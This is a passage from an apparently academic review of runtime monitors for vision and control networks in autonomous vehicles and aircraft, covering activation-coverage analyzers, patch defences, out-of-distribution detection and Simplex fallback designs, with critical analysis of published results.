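Most of the unsafe inputs came from the same attacks, at the same strengths, as the examples used to set the thresholds. The results for these inputs therefore show how well the analyzer recognises threats its designers anticipated. Only the results for patches and out-of-distribution inputs provide evidence about new threats, and both have weaknesses.

The test inputs were training images with added perturbations, so a method that detects unfamiliar pixel noise had an advantage. Out-of-distribution inputs normally include night scenes for a network trained on daytime photographs, or an obstacle it has never seen, and Rossolini gives examples of this kind in his thesis. The test contained nothing similar, not even letters or clothing for the digit classifier.

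The paper's description of these perturbations is also inconsistent. According to the printed formula, the size of step $k$ is $0.02/(k+1)^2$, so 80 steps can change a pixel by at most 0.013, which is less than the weakest adversarial attack in the test. Yet Rossolini and colleagues describe the perturbations as large and say that the images often stopped making sense to a human. Either the printed formula or the printed settings must differ from those they used, which makes the 100% detection rate hard to reproduce or interpret.

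The patches were always in the top-left corner to avoid covering the object. In digit images that corner is usually black. If it is black in every trusted image of a class, a first-layer neuron that receives input only from the corner has the same output for all of them. Its stored range is then a single value, and any change in its activation counts as a deviation. A patch of 8 × 8 pixels can affect 64 positions of each 5 × 5 filter, or 1,280 of the 11,520 first-layer neurons. That could easily explain why Single-Range Coverage detected every patch. A patch over the digit or the clothing would have been a harder test.

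The safe inputs were easy too, because all had scores above 0.9. A real system would also have to process correctly classified images with lower scores, so its false alarm rate could be higher than the published 0.9% for digits and 11% for clothing.

Safe images were selected only if they scored above 0.9, but adversarial examples needed only 0.8. Rejecting every input that scored 0.9 or below would therefore have flagged any attack between the two limits with no false alarms. Rossolini and colleagues don't report how many attacks this would have caught, so it is unclear how much the analyzer adds to a simple score check.

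The tests also lacked a control with harmless noise. If random changes of the same size had triggered as many alarms as the attacks, the analyzer would be detecting altered pixels in general rather than attacks specifically. That could still be useful, but a noisy camera sensor would cause constant false alarms.

The attack described earlier, which exploits knowledge of the signature, cut Single-Range Coverage's detection rate on MNIST from 98.4% to 74.9%, and retuning the thresholds raised it to 92.5%. The retuning used examples of the same attack, so the 92.5% rate does not show how well the analyzer would detect a different one.

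### Printed patches and driving scenes

Rossolini argues in his thesis that an attacker who can alter the digital image inside a car's computer has easier ways to cause trouble, such as inserting invalid pixel values. He considers physical objects a more realistic threat. The Pisa group's later defences are therefore designed to detect patches and billboards that fool the network through the camera.

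These defences rely on over-activation, the tendency of adversarial patches to produce unusually high activations. *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) describes one called Z-Mask. Like a coverage analyzer, Z-Mask compares live activations with a record from normal images, but it stores a mean and standard deviation for each channel and keeps no separate record for each class.

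At run time, Z-Mask calculates how many standard deviations each activation is from its channel's mean. It then averages these values over neighbouring positions, first in large windows and then in smaller ones, so that isolated peaks fade and connected regions stand out. Early layers locate these regions precisely, but harmless objects can also produce high activations in those layers. Deeper layers are better at separating adversarial regions from harmless ones but locate them less precisely. Z-Mask combines the maps from early and deeper layers, blanks out the suspicious pixels and runs the network again.

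The main driving test used Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs, and networks that assign every pixel to a class such as road or pedestrian. The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the number of pixels the network correctly assigns to that class is divided by the number that belong to it in the prediction, the true labelling or both. The mIoU is the average of these ratios over all classes. The largest patches covered about 9% of the image, and the score ignored the pixels under the patch.

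| Network | No patch | Large patch, no defence | Large patch, Z-Mask | Random patch, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDRNet | 77.8% | 53.2% | 69.1% | 76.1% |
| BiSeNet | 68.7% | 22.0% | 62.1% | 65.3% |
| ICNet | 78.5% | 43.0% | 74.7% | 74.6% |

The random patch is a useful control because it covers the same area but isn't designed to fool the network. Z-Mask brought ICNet's score back to the random-patch level and BiSeNet's close to it, while DDRNet's remained seven points below. On images without a patch, Z-Mask lowered the scores by at most 0.3 points. It detected every patch in this test, but so did two simpler detectors that add up the activations in one layer. Its more complex method therefore helped mainly to locate and remove the patch.

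A second test used more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches, with settings chosen on digital patches. Z-Mask had an AUROC of 98.6% with one object detector and 98.7% with another, compared with 95.3% to 98.0% for the simpler methods. This test gives better evidence than the digit test with corner patches, because the patches were real objects and the settings were not chosen on the test photographs. However, the 1,000 images without patches came from a different collection, so differences between the collections may have made the task easier.

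Rossolini and colleagues also designed patches to evade Z-Mask, but those that escaped detection had little effect on the network's output. In their explanation, a physical patch needs high activations to do damage, so evading the monitor also weakens the attack. However, many of the inputs made with knowledge of the digit analyzer's signature both fooled the network and escaped detection.

### Simulated billboards

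*Attention-Based Real-Time Defenses for Physical Adversarial Attacks in Vision Applications* (Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo, 2023) describes ACAT, which tracks an adversarial patch from one video frame to the next. Once another method, such as Z-Mask, has found the patch, ACAT notes which channels the patch over-activates and looks for the same pattern in an early layer of the network on later frames. This lets ACAT mask the patch without running the network twice.

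The test used nine scenes from the CARLA driving simulator, each with 50 images of an adversarial billboard. The next table shows the average change in mIoU across the scenes, in percentage points. Without an attack, average mIoU was 25.8% for BiSeNet and 33.3% for DDRNet, far below their scores on Cityscapes.

| Defence | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6.1 | −3.2 |
| Z-Mask | −3.9 | −2.7 |
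| ACAT, started by Z-Mask | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| ACAT, started with a perfect mask | −2.0 | −0.7 |

Z-Mask recovered only about a third of the loss on BiSeNet and a sixth on DDRNet. In four of the nine DDRNet scenes, the result was worse with Z-Mask than with no defence. In one of them, the loss was 2.3 points without a defence and 5.6 with Z-Mask. Some of the billboards did little harm, so a badly placed mask could easily do more damage than the attack.

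ACAT's performance depends heavily on the first mask it receives. In one BiSeNet scene, the billboard lowered the score by 2.9 points without a defence, by 5.9 with ACAT when Z-Mask supplied the first mask, and by only 0.6 with ACAT when the first mask was perfect. The images were separate views, not a continuous video, so the test could not measure how well ACAT tracks a billboard as a car approaches it.

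The researchers inserted moving patches into Cityscapes videos. Starting from a perfect mask, ACAT produced masks that overlapped the true patch area by about 92% on BiSeNet and 86% on DDRNet. Z-Mask's overlap was 66% to 75%. When ACAT added up the early-layer activations without giving more weight to the channels that the patch affected, the overlap on DDRNet was almost zero. High activations in an early layer were therefore not enough to locate a patch in this network, and range methods that depend on the first layer may have the same problem.

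In their 2025 overview of the laboratory's work, Rossolini and colleagues acknowledge that many defences still have problems in complex driving scenes.

### Natural images and large networks

The 2021 paper expressed hope that coverage analysis would extend to larger networks such as ResNet and to ImageNet. The 2025 overview reports no tests of the four coverage methods on either, so the closest evidence comes from related monitors.

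In 2026 Yahiaoui and colleagues tested their clustered range monitor on images from other datasets, including handwritten digits and photographs. On CIFAR-10 its AUROC was 90.7% for images that resembled the training data and 94.5% for very different ones. These results are good but fall short of the perfect detection that range methods achieved on the artificial inputs in 2021.

The best summary depended on which unfamiliar images were tested. Yahiaoui and colleagues found that the fraction of positions where a channel is active worked best on its own for very different images on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 95.8%. For similar images on CIFAR-100, it reached only 72.1%, compared with 79.6% for ranges on the last hidden layer alone. They also applied the monitor to ResNet-50 on ImageNet and to two vision transformers, and describe it as competitive beyond convolutional networks.

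*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides a much harder test. It identifies 655 images in ImageNet's own validation set that show something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. A classifier limited to those classes cannot label such an image correctly, even though the image may look much like a known class and activate the network in a similar way.

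The tests covered 21 detectors on eight large networks. The detectors included Neuron Activation Coverage but no range or box monitor. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the best detector for each network flagged between 19.8% and 35.6% of the new images. Neuron Activation Coverage was the best detector on one network, SwinV2-B, where it flagged 26.7%.

Results on a single network, EVA02-L, show how much the choice of unfamiliar images matters:

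| Unfamiliar images | Best detection rate | Best detector |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 98.8% | ViM |
| NINCO, a manually checked collection | 83.1% | Mahalanobis++ |
| IN1k-OOD | 51.8% | Neuron Activation Coverage |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 35.0% | Mahalanobis++ |

(Mahalanobis++ is a version of the Mahalanobis distance that first scales every set of activations to the same length.)

Even these rates are optimistic, because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each collection after seeing the results, whereas an engineer would have to choose one in advance. The small size of the new collection matters less, because it adds less than four percentage points of uncertainty to each rate.

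## Whether unusual activations mean a wrong output

A coverage analyzer detects unfamiliar activations, but safe control depends on whether the output is correct. A network can produce a correct output when its activations are unfamiliar, or a wrong one when they are familiar. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, tested three monitors on a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. Together the monitors rejected 41% of the images, but the error rate among the accepted ones fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

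### Four cases

Activations count as familiar here if they have few enough deviations for the analyzer to accept the output.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar activations | Correct acceptance | Missed error |
| Unfamiliar activations | False alarm | Detected error |

Coverage analysis correctly accepted the ordinary 8, which had two deviations, and detected the false 6, which had 63. But rejecting safe inputs and accepting adversarial ones were also common in the tests by Rossolini and colleagues. On clothing images, Single-Range Coverage rejected 11% of safe inputs and accepted 18.7% of the Carlini-Wagner adversarial examples.

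The signature cannot show how often the analyzer misses errors, because the trusted set contains only correct answers. If 99% of correct answers and 99% of wrong answers have familiar activations, the analyzer is useless, but its signature is the same as it would be if every wrong answer had unusual activations.

The 2021 tests do not establish whether unusual activations indicate ordinary mistakes, because all the unsafe inputs were images that an algorithm had altered. The clothing classifier also got about 890 of its 10,000 unaltered test images wrong, but the tests had no category for these errors. The CIFAR-10 results of Hashemi and colleagues showed that such errors are hard for related monitors to detect.

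### Errors that leave no trace in the activations

In the six-neuron network from the first section, the inputs (0.1, 0) and (0.08, 0.08) both give activations of 0.4, 0 and 0 in the first hidden layer, so all later activations are identical too. If the inputs belong to different classes, the network misclassifies at least one of them. No method that uses only hidden activations can identify which input is misclassified, whether it stores ranges or searches for nearest neighbours.

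Exact matches are unlikely across the 11,520 first-layer neurons of the digit classifier. Close matches are more likely in later layers, because training makes them respond similarly to images of the same class. If the network has learned to ignore a detail that matters, such as a small plate that changes the meaning of a road sign, activations in the later layers may look normal even though the output is wrong.

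Wrong labels can also hide errors. If someone labelled a group of lorries as buses and the network learned the mistake, the signature for buses will include those lorries.

Rossolini and colleagues describe another problem that can arise when most training objects of one class appear against a similar background. The network may learn the background instead of the object, then confidently assign that class to a different object against the same background. Neurons that respond to the background would behave normally, so an analyzer could detect the error only if other neurons responded to the unfamiliar object.

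### Attacks that keep activations in range

An attacker can also search for missed errors deliberately. The attack that Rossolini and colleagues designed against their own analyzer adds a penalty for every activation outside its stored range:

$$L_S = \sum_{k,j}\Big[\max(0,\, v_{k,j}-v^{\max}_{\hat y,k,j}) + \max(0,\, v^{\min}_{\hat y,k,j}-v_{k,j})\Big].$$

A neuron with a range of 0 to 2.5 and an activation of 3 adds 0.5 to the penalty. At each step, the attack changes the pixels to increase the classification error and reduce the penalty. A weight γ between 0 and 1 balances these two goals.

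With γ = 0, the attack did not account for the ranges. Raising γ to 0.75 caused the fall in digit detection described earlier and reduced Single-Range Coverage's detection of altered clothing images from 96.8% to 87.4%. With γ = 1, the attack optimized only for keeping activations in range and produced no adversarial examples.

These rates may overstate how well the analyzer resists such an attack. According to the paper's definitions, the penalty uses the ranges of the class the network assigned to the original image, but the analyzer compares the altered image with the signature of its new, wrong class. If the experiments followed these definitions, an attack aimed at the new class's ranges might escape detection more often.

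### What the critics of neuron coverage measured

Doubts about coverage first arose in testing, where researchers had hoped that test sets with higher coverage would reveal more faults. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined this in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, using 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. Of the eight networks they used, six classified digits or CIFAR-10 photographs and two predicted steering angles.

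They altered the images with two standard attacks, projected gradient descent and Carlini-Wagner. To raise coverage, they added a term that rewarded more even activation within a layer. They then compared neuron coverage, at four thresholds, with three properties of each test set. In the table, a correlation is strong if its absolute value is at least 0.7.

| Property of the test set | Strong correlations in the hoped-for direction | Correlations in the opposite direction |
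|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| How natural the images look | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| How evenly the answers are spread over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The top row needs some caution because fooling the network and evening out its activations were competing goals in the same optimisation. As the weight on even activation increased from zero to its maximum, the average attack success rate fell from 65% to 35%. This trade-off could explain some of the negative correlations. Harel-Canada and colleagues also say their result concerns correlation, not causation.

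A smaller experiment explains the uneven answers. It started with 300 correctly classified digits, 30 from each class. After the images were altered to raise coverage by about 40%, the network labelled 45% of them as 8. Eights tend to activate more neurons than other digits, so making an image more like an 8 is an easy way to increase coverage. This is another reason for a monitor to keep a separate signature for each class.

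Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, studied eight networks trained on digits, house numbers or CIFAR-10. They added 250 adversarial images to each training set ten times, choosing those that raised coverage the most, and retrained the network after each addition. Coverage rose, but none of their robustness measures improved steadily. Most correlations between coverage and robustness were below 0.4, which they class as low.

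Two of their other results matter more for monitoring. They modified a gradient-based attack to limit how much its images increased coverage, and it still succeeded almost 100% of the time on every network. They also counted the distinct patterns formed by the two most active neurons in each layer. Unaltered images added new patterns almost as fast as adversarial ones, so a new pattern was only weak evidence of an attack. This fits the poor detection performance of Neuron Rank Coverage, which also relies on the most active neurons.

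Other studies also found coverage to be a poor indicator of robustness or faults. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports correlations of −0.16 to −0.29 between neuron coverage and CLEVER, a score that estimates how much an input must change to fool a network. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) covers 210 combinations of networks, datasets, coverage criteria and test-set sizes. Coverage rarely had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults, and no criterion was consistently useful.

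Research on coverage-guided testing has continued despite the dispute. Guo and colleagues say researchers in the field assume that higher coverage is linked to finding more errors, but their 2025 survey still lists the relationship between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open challenge.

### How far the reply succeeds

Rossolini and colleagues reply that the two 2020 studies do not apply to their analyzer, because it has a different purpose and uses coverage differently. They add that their detection results show a substantial correlation between adversarial examples and the analyzer's measurements.

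Adversarial examples can add little coverage to a test set and still be easy to detect at run time. Suppose a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 4 over all the training images but only from 0 to 1 over trusted images of 6s. If an image wrongly classified as a 6 produces an activation of 3, it adds nothing to coverage, because images of other digits have already produced that value. The analyzer still counts the activation as a deviation from class 6.

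A more recent criticism of coverage is also largely irrelevant to monitoring. Kim and colleagues examined Neural Coverage, a 2023 criterion based on the distribution of a whole layer's activations. They found that adding a test can lower the score and that the score can depend on the order of the tests. These flaws are serious when comparing test sets, but they don't matter for a monitor that scores one input at a time against a fixed record.

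Other objections to coverage as a test criterion do apply to monitoring. Harel-Canada and colleagues question whether a single neuron is a meaningful unit. They cite a visualisation in which one neuron responds to cats, foxes and cars, and argue that neurons in a layer work together. A monitor that checks each neuron separately has the same weakness as a test criterion that counts them separately.

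*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that when a criterion divides the possible activations into many small regions, adversarial examples occur throughout them, while the available natural examples are sparse. A monitor can therefore miss adversarial examples that fall in regions trusted inputs have already reached. It can also raise false alarms on new natural inputs that fall in regions no trusted input has reached.

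The detection results are also weaker evidence than the reply suggests. They show an association for particular attacks on images of digits and clothing, and the attack with the range penalty weakened it considerably. The 2020 studies did not test the analyzer, so they cannot refute it, but several of their reasons for doubt still apply to it.

### Rossolini's later view

Rossolini is more cautious in his thesis. He writes that the results of the monitoring work agree with the critics' observations, though the work has a different purpose. He also says the methods gave limited protection on more complex networks and datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but gives no figures for this.

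He recommends describing the activations of a group of neurons as a distribution instead of treating each neuron as a separate decision unit. The design requirements behind Neural Coverage are similar, and include capturing correlations between neurons and how densely the training activations fill each region.

However, he disagrees that every bad input produces unusual activations within a layer, because an attacker can design an input whose activations look normal there. He therefore wants criteria to cover all layers and the connections between them, which would require more computation. Such criteria might expose an attack that looks normal in one layer, but they could not distinguish two inputs that produce identical activations throughout the network.

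Rossolini also wants researchers to check whether individual neurons correspond to distinct behaviours, and to make the patterns a criterion detects understandable to people. An engineer can learn little about what went wrong from an alarm that identifies 63 first-layer neurons.

### Three types of monitor

Dario and colleagues argue that research on monitors has mixed up three different tasks. Their framework separates them:

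| Type of monitor | What it detects | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | Conditions the system was not designed for | Usually rules applied to sensor readings, such as position |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) | Inputs unlike the training data, within the permitted conditions | The input itself, such as an image's brightness |
| Out-of-model-scope (OMS) | Signs that this particular network is making an error | The network's activations or outputs |

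A network's model scope is the set of inputs it handles correctly. Two networks trained on the same images can have different scopes, and mapping a scope completely would require knowing the right answer for every possible input.

A coverage analyzer belongs in the bottom row because it examines activations. Dario and colleagues put most "out-of-distribution" detectors there too, because one cannot tell from unusual activations whether the input was unfamiliar or the network misinterpreted a familiar one. They conclude that researchers should judge such monitors by whether they catch wrong outputs, including wrong outputs on inputs from the same source as the training data.

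A high detection rate for clothing images shown to a digit classifier is little evidence that the monitor would detect ordinary misread digits. The rate does show that the monitor can reject inputs for which no correct digit exists.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used LARD, a dataset of runway images. They kept the 7,868 (64%) of its 12,212 synthetic training images that met the operating conditions. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, on 6,410 of these images, showing 22 runways, and used the other 1,458, showing five different runways, for validation. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, and some of these images were outside the operating conditions.

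The network draws a box around each runway it detects. A detection counted as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together. An image counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported a false one.

The three monitors worked as follows:

- The position monitor (ODD) checked that the aircraft was inside a permitted approach cone. For example, it had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll angle of at most 10° in either direction.
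- The image monitor (OOD) measured brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected an image if any value was extreme compared with the training images.
- The box monitor (OMS) applied the clustered boxes described earlier to the last layer before the final output, using only correct detections to build them.

The experiment used three safety metrics, each a share of all images. Safety gain is the share with wrong outputs that were rejected, residual hazard is the share with wrong outputs that were accepted, and availability cost is the share with correct outputs that were rejected. These correspond to three of the four cases above. The last column of the table is calculated from the published results.

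| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Box | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Position and image | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Position and box | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Image and box | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
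| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The single monitors caught similar numbers of errors, but the box monitor rejected less than half as many correct answers as either of the others. It flagged 19.8% of the images the network got wrong and 8.3% of those it got right, compared with 20.3% and 18.8% for the image monitor and 22.8% and 19.9% for the position monitor. The network got only about 447 images wrong, so the small gaps for the image and position monitors could be due to chance. On these images, unusual brightness or position was almost no evidence that the network was wrong.

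The position monitor is also justified because it keeps the system within the conditions its designers specified. Rejecting a correct answer outside those conditions may be intended, even though the metric penalises it.

All three monitors together caught 48% of the errors. Three independent monitors with the same individual detection rates would be expected to catch 51%, even if they picked images at random. Dario and colleagues interpret the combined safety gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but the result shows only that the monitors reject different images, not that each one catches a different type of error.

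### Corrupted images

The second experiment applied five kinds of corruption to the test images, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position did not change, so the position monitor could not detect the corruption. The next table shows the share of images with wrong outputs and the share with right outputs that each monitor rejected, calculated from some of the published results.

| Corruption | Images the network got wrong | Image monitor: wrong / right rejected | Box monitor: wrong / right rejected |
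|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24.2% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Heavy fog | 29.3% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Strong brightness | 60.5% | 100% / 100% | 34% / 25% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 100% / 99.7% | 12% / 17% |
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

When the corruption was obvious, the image monitor caught almost all the errors by rejecting almost every image. This is sensible under heavy noise, where four out of five answers were wrong, but under light noise it also discarded the 68% of images that the network got right.

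On images with heavy noise, the box monitor rejected 46% of the network's right answers and only 6% of its wrong ones, so an alarm was evidence that the network was correct. This is probably because the monitor examines only the values associated with detected runways. If noise makes the network miss the runway altogether, there is no detection to check, so a monitor of this type may be unable to flag the error.

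Unfamiliarity can therefore be a useful sign of generally bad conditions while giving little indication of whether the output for an individual image is wrong. Suppose half of all images were clean and half had heavy noise. The image monitor would reject 84% of the wrong answers and 34% of the right ones, even though it barely separates right from wrong answers among the clean images and does not separate them at all among the noisy ones.

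Dario and colleagues recommend using the image monitor first to remove clearly unfamiliar images, then the box monitor for finer decisions on the rest. They expect corrupted images to be rare, so they accept rejecting them. The system's stated operating conditions also exclude fog, since they require clear daylight, but the dataset contained no weather readings for the position monitor to use. They still conclude that the system is available too little of the time with these monitors for safety-critical use.

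## Using the confidence value in a control loop

A confidence value makes a vehicle safer only if the control system responds to it, for instance by slowing the vehicle or handing control to a simpler program. The established design for such a handover is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor can switch from a complex controller to a simple, safe one. Engineers have built several such systems around neural networks, but most of their monitors check position, speed and distance. The closest tests of a signal like coverage come from aircraft taxiing.

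### The Simplex architecture step by step

The design that Biondi and colleagues proposed in 2019 splits one computer into two domains. A hypervisor, a small program underneath both operating systems, isolates the domains so that a crash or break-in cannot spread from one to the other. The untrusted domain runs Linux, the cameras and the neural networks. The protected domain runs a real-time operating system, the monitor and the safe controller. A control cycle has five steps:

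1. The networks calculate commands from camera images and other sensor readings.
2. The hypervisor passes these commands to the protected domain, which merges them into one by voting.
3. The safe controller calculates its own command from simpler sensors.
4. The monitor checks the networks' command against the simpler sensors and chooses between the two commands.
5. The protected domain sends the chosen command to the motors, steering or brakes, which the untrusted domain cannot reach.

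With this split, only the hypervisor and the protected domain need to be certified, not the networks. However, the safe controller must then be able to keep the vehicle safe whatever the sensor readings are.

A network can also fail by producing a command too late, because the hardware that runs it has unpredictable delays. The monitor therefore includes a watchdog, a timer that triggers the switch if no command arrives by the deadline.

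If the same limit is used for leaving the network and returning to it, a signal that fluctuates around that limit would switch control back and forth, which could make the vehicle unstable. Hysteresis prevents this by setting a stricter limit for returning to the network than for leaving it.

An optional simulator runs copies of the networks on a model of the vehicle to find dangerous commands in advance. Biondi and colleagues argue that switching early may let the vehicle keep operating, while switching late may leave time only for a safe stop.

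The monitor was considered probably the hardest part to design, and it remains difficult. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the safe controller can recover.

### Where a confidence value would enter

The monitor could read a confidence value alongside the command and the simpler sensors, but the activations used to compute it come from the untrusted domain. If the analyzer runs next to the network, an attacker who controls that domain can send a confidence value of 1 every time. Moving the analyzer to the protected domain would require copying about 61 kB of activations per image for the digit classifier, and the attacker could still falsify them on the way. The monitor can therefore safely trigger the fallback when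 the value is low, but it should never let a high value override another alarm.

The next table shows the effect of hysteresis on a made-up sequence of eight images, with τ = 10.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviations η | 4 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| Confidence value c | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| One limit at 0.5 | network | safe | network | safe | network | safe | network | network |
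| Leave below 0.5, return above 0.9 | network | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe | network |

The single limit causes six switches and the pair of limits causes two. But a return limit of 0.9 allows at most one deviation, and the ordinary 8 in the earlier example had two. A vehicle with this rule could stay under the safe controller long after the danger had passed, so engineers need to choose the return limit from data on safe inputs as well.

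The control loop can also deadlock. If the safe controller stops a car in front of an unfamiliar object, the view stays unfamiliar, so the confidence value stays low. The car would need a person or some other source of information to start moving again.

### How far a vehicle travels before it reacts

A small rover built by Nesti and colleagues provides realistic numbers for a timing example. It works in cycles of 100 milliseconds and can reach about 3 m/s. It has no coverage analyzer, but assume that one checks its camera images, that the monitor waits for three flagged images in a row to screen out isolated false alarms, and that the rover brakes at 2 m/s².

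| Step | Time | Distance at 3 m/s | Distance at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next image | up to 100 ms | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| Run the network, analyzer and monitor | up to 100 ms | 0.30 m | 0.10 m |
| Wait for two more flagged images | 200 ms | 0.60 m | 0.20 m |
| Brake to a stop | 1.5 s or 0.5 s | 2.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.9 s or 0.9 s | 3.45 m | 0.65 m |

The handover takes almost no time. In more than 99% of measurements, a message made the round trip between the domains in 10 microseconds or less, during which the rover moves at most 0.03 mm. Almost all the delay before braking comes from waiting for images and processing them. If the rover acted on the first flagged image, it would start braking 0.6 m sooner at 3 m/s, but there would be more false alarms. A car at 25 m/s (90 km/h) would travel 10 m in the 400 milliseconds before braking starts.

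The table's values also hold only if the analyzer flags every unsafe image. If each unsafe image had an independent 50% chance of being flagged, the analyzer would need 14 images on average to flag three in a row, and the rover would travel about 4 m before it began to brake.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018) reports a driving experiment in which an uncertainty score for steering networks peaked between 1.17 and 5.17 seconds before crashes, which would usually be enough time to brake. This gives some idea of how much warning a network's internal signals could provide, but the score is not a coverage measure. The researchers also identified the peaks afterwards, and a controller cannot tell at run time whether a higher peak will follow.

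### Networks that output a number

The coverage methods need a predicted class to select a signature. A steering network outputs an angle, and a motor controller outputs a torque or voltage, so neither provides a predicted class.

The trusted set is also difficult to build, because there is no softmax score to filter by and a correct output is hard to define. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) points out that the best steering angle for a new scene is generally unknown, and it is hard to decide in advance how large a difference counts as an error.

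One option is to divide the outputs into bins and treat each bin as a class. Suppose a steering network had 15,220 monitored neurons and 20,000 trusted images. With a single signature, the earlier formula gives a limit of 1.5 deviations for the average safe image. With 20 equal bins of 1,000 images, the limit rises to 30. A bin for rare sharp turns with only 100 images would have a limit of 301, so the analyzer would be least reliable on sharp turns, where steering matters most. Bins also create artificial boundaries. Angles of 4.9° and 5.1° might use different signatures even though the road looks the same. Comparing each input with neighbouring bins as well, and taking the lowest deviation count, would make the change at a boundary less abrupt.

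The 2018 uncertainty experiment included steering networks with both continuous and binned outputs, but it did not test activation signatures for the bins.

Keeping one signature for all outputs avoids both problems. Cheng's race-track monitor did this for a network that outputs waypoints, and it raised few false alarms. But a single signature cannot reveal a mismatch between the activations and the output. Suppose a neuron reaches 4 on left-hand bends but never exceeds 1 on straight roads. If the network steers straight while this neuron is at 3.5, the activation deviates from a signature for straight steering but not from one covering all angles.

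Engineers can also monitor only the perception network, if it is a classifier, and leave the later calculations to conventional checks. Cheng and colleagues took this approach in 2018 with a system for motorway driving. Its classifier receives lane positions and boxes around the detected vehicles, and either selects the vehicle directly ahead or indicates that there is none. An activation monitor can use that output as the predicted class. The monitor cannot detect a mistake in the speed or steering calculation that follows, and many perception networks output distances or positions, which again leaves the monitor without a predicted class.

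### Activation rules on a taxiing network

The most informative test with continuous outputs uses a different approach that learns from examples of errors. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) studied TaxiNet, a Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's distance from a taxiway's centreline in metres and its heading error in degrees. They reduced these continuous outputs to two classes, unacceptable if off by more than 1 m or 5° and acceptable otherwise.

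They used Prophecy, a tool that finds rules linking a network's activations to its behaviour. It fits a decision tree to the activations of 160 neurons in three late layers. One rule combines eight conditions, such as neuron 50 in the second of these layers having an activation of at most 3.31. Of the 5,554 images used to find the rules, 755 satisfied all eight conditions, and the network was wrong on all 755. In *Case Study*, Kadron, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) had already used the tool on a centreline network, mainly to explain its behaviour, and had experimented with rules for sequences of images.

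As a run-time check, the rules rejected 1,983 of 11,108 images, or 17.9%:

| | All images | Accepted images | Rejected images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean position error | 1.185 m | 1.07 m | 1.7 m |
| Mean heading error | 7.86° | 6.39° | 14.6° |

The rejected images were harder, particularly for estimating the heading. For their safety analysis, Păsăreanu and colleagues also divided the heading into three bins. Their counts imply that the rules rejected 34% of the images with the wrong heading bin and 11% of those with the right one. This is clearly better than chance, but the rules still accepted two thirds of the images with the wrong bin.

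After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after a set number of consecutive failures (ten in the published model). If each picture passed independently with a probability of 82.1%, ten failures in a row would occur about once in 30 million attempts. Real pictures are not independent, since a dirty lens or fog would affect all ten.

In a mathematical model of the whole aircraft, the probabilities of leaving the taxiway or turning too far were lower when the system used the rules. However, the model assumes that the aircraft does not move while the camera takes another picture, and that the images come from the same source as the test data. The second assumption excludes many of the unfamiliar conditions that a monitor is supposed to detect.

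*Prophecy* (2025) describes a newer version of the tool that includes a monitor for classifiers. The monitor counts how many rules for correct answers and how many for incorrect answers an input satisfies, and reports "uncertain" if the counts are equal.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti and colleagues (2026) built the Simplex architecture for two machines, each with one neural network as its complex controller. The monitors use the physical state and no signal from inside the network.

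The first machine is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole at its end. A network with 128 hidden neurons calculates the motor command from two angles and their rates of change. The safe controller is a conventional linear one, which can recover the pole only if it is close enough to upright. The researchers approximated the recoverable states by an ellipsoid and defined an instability index

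$$I(x) = x^{\top} P x,$$

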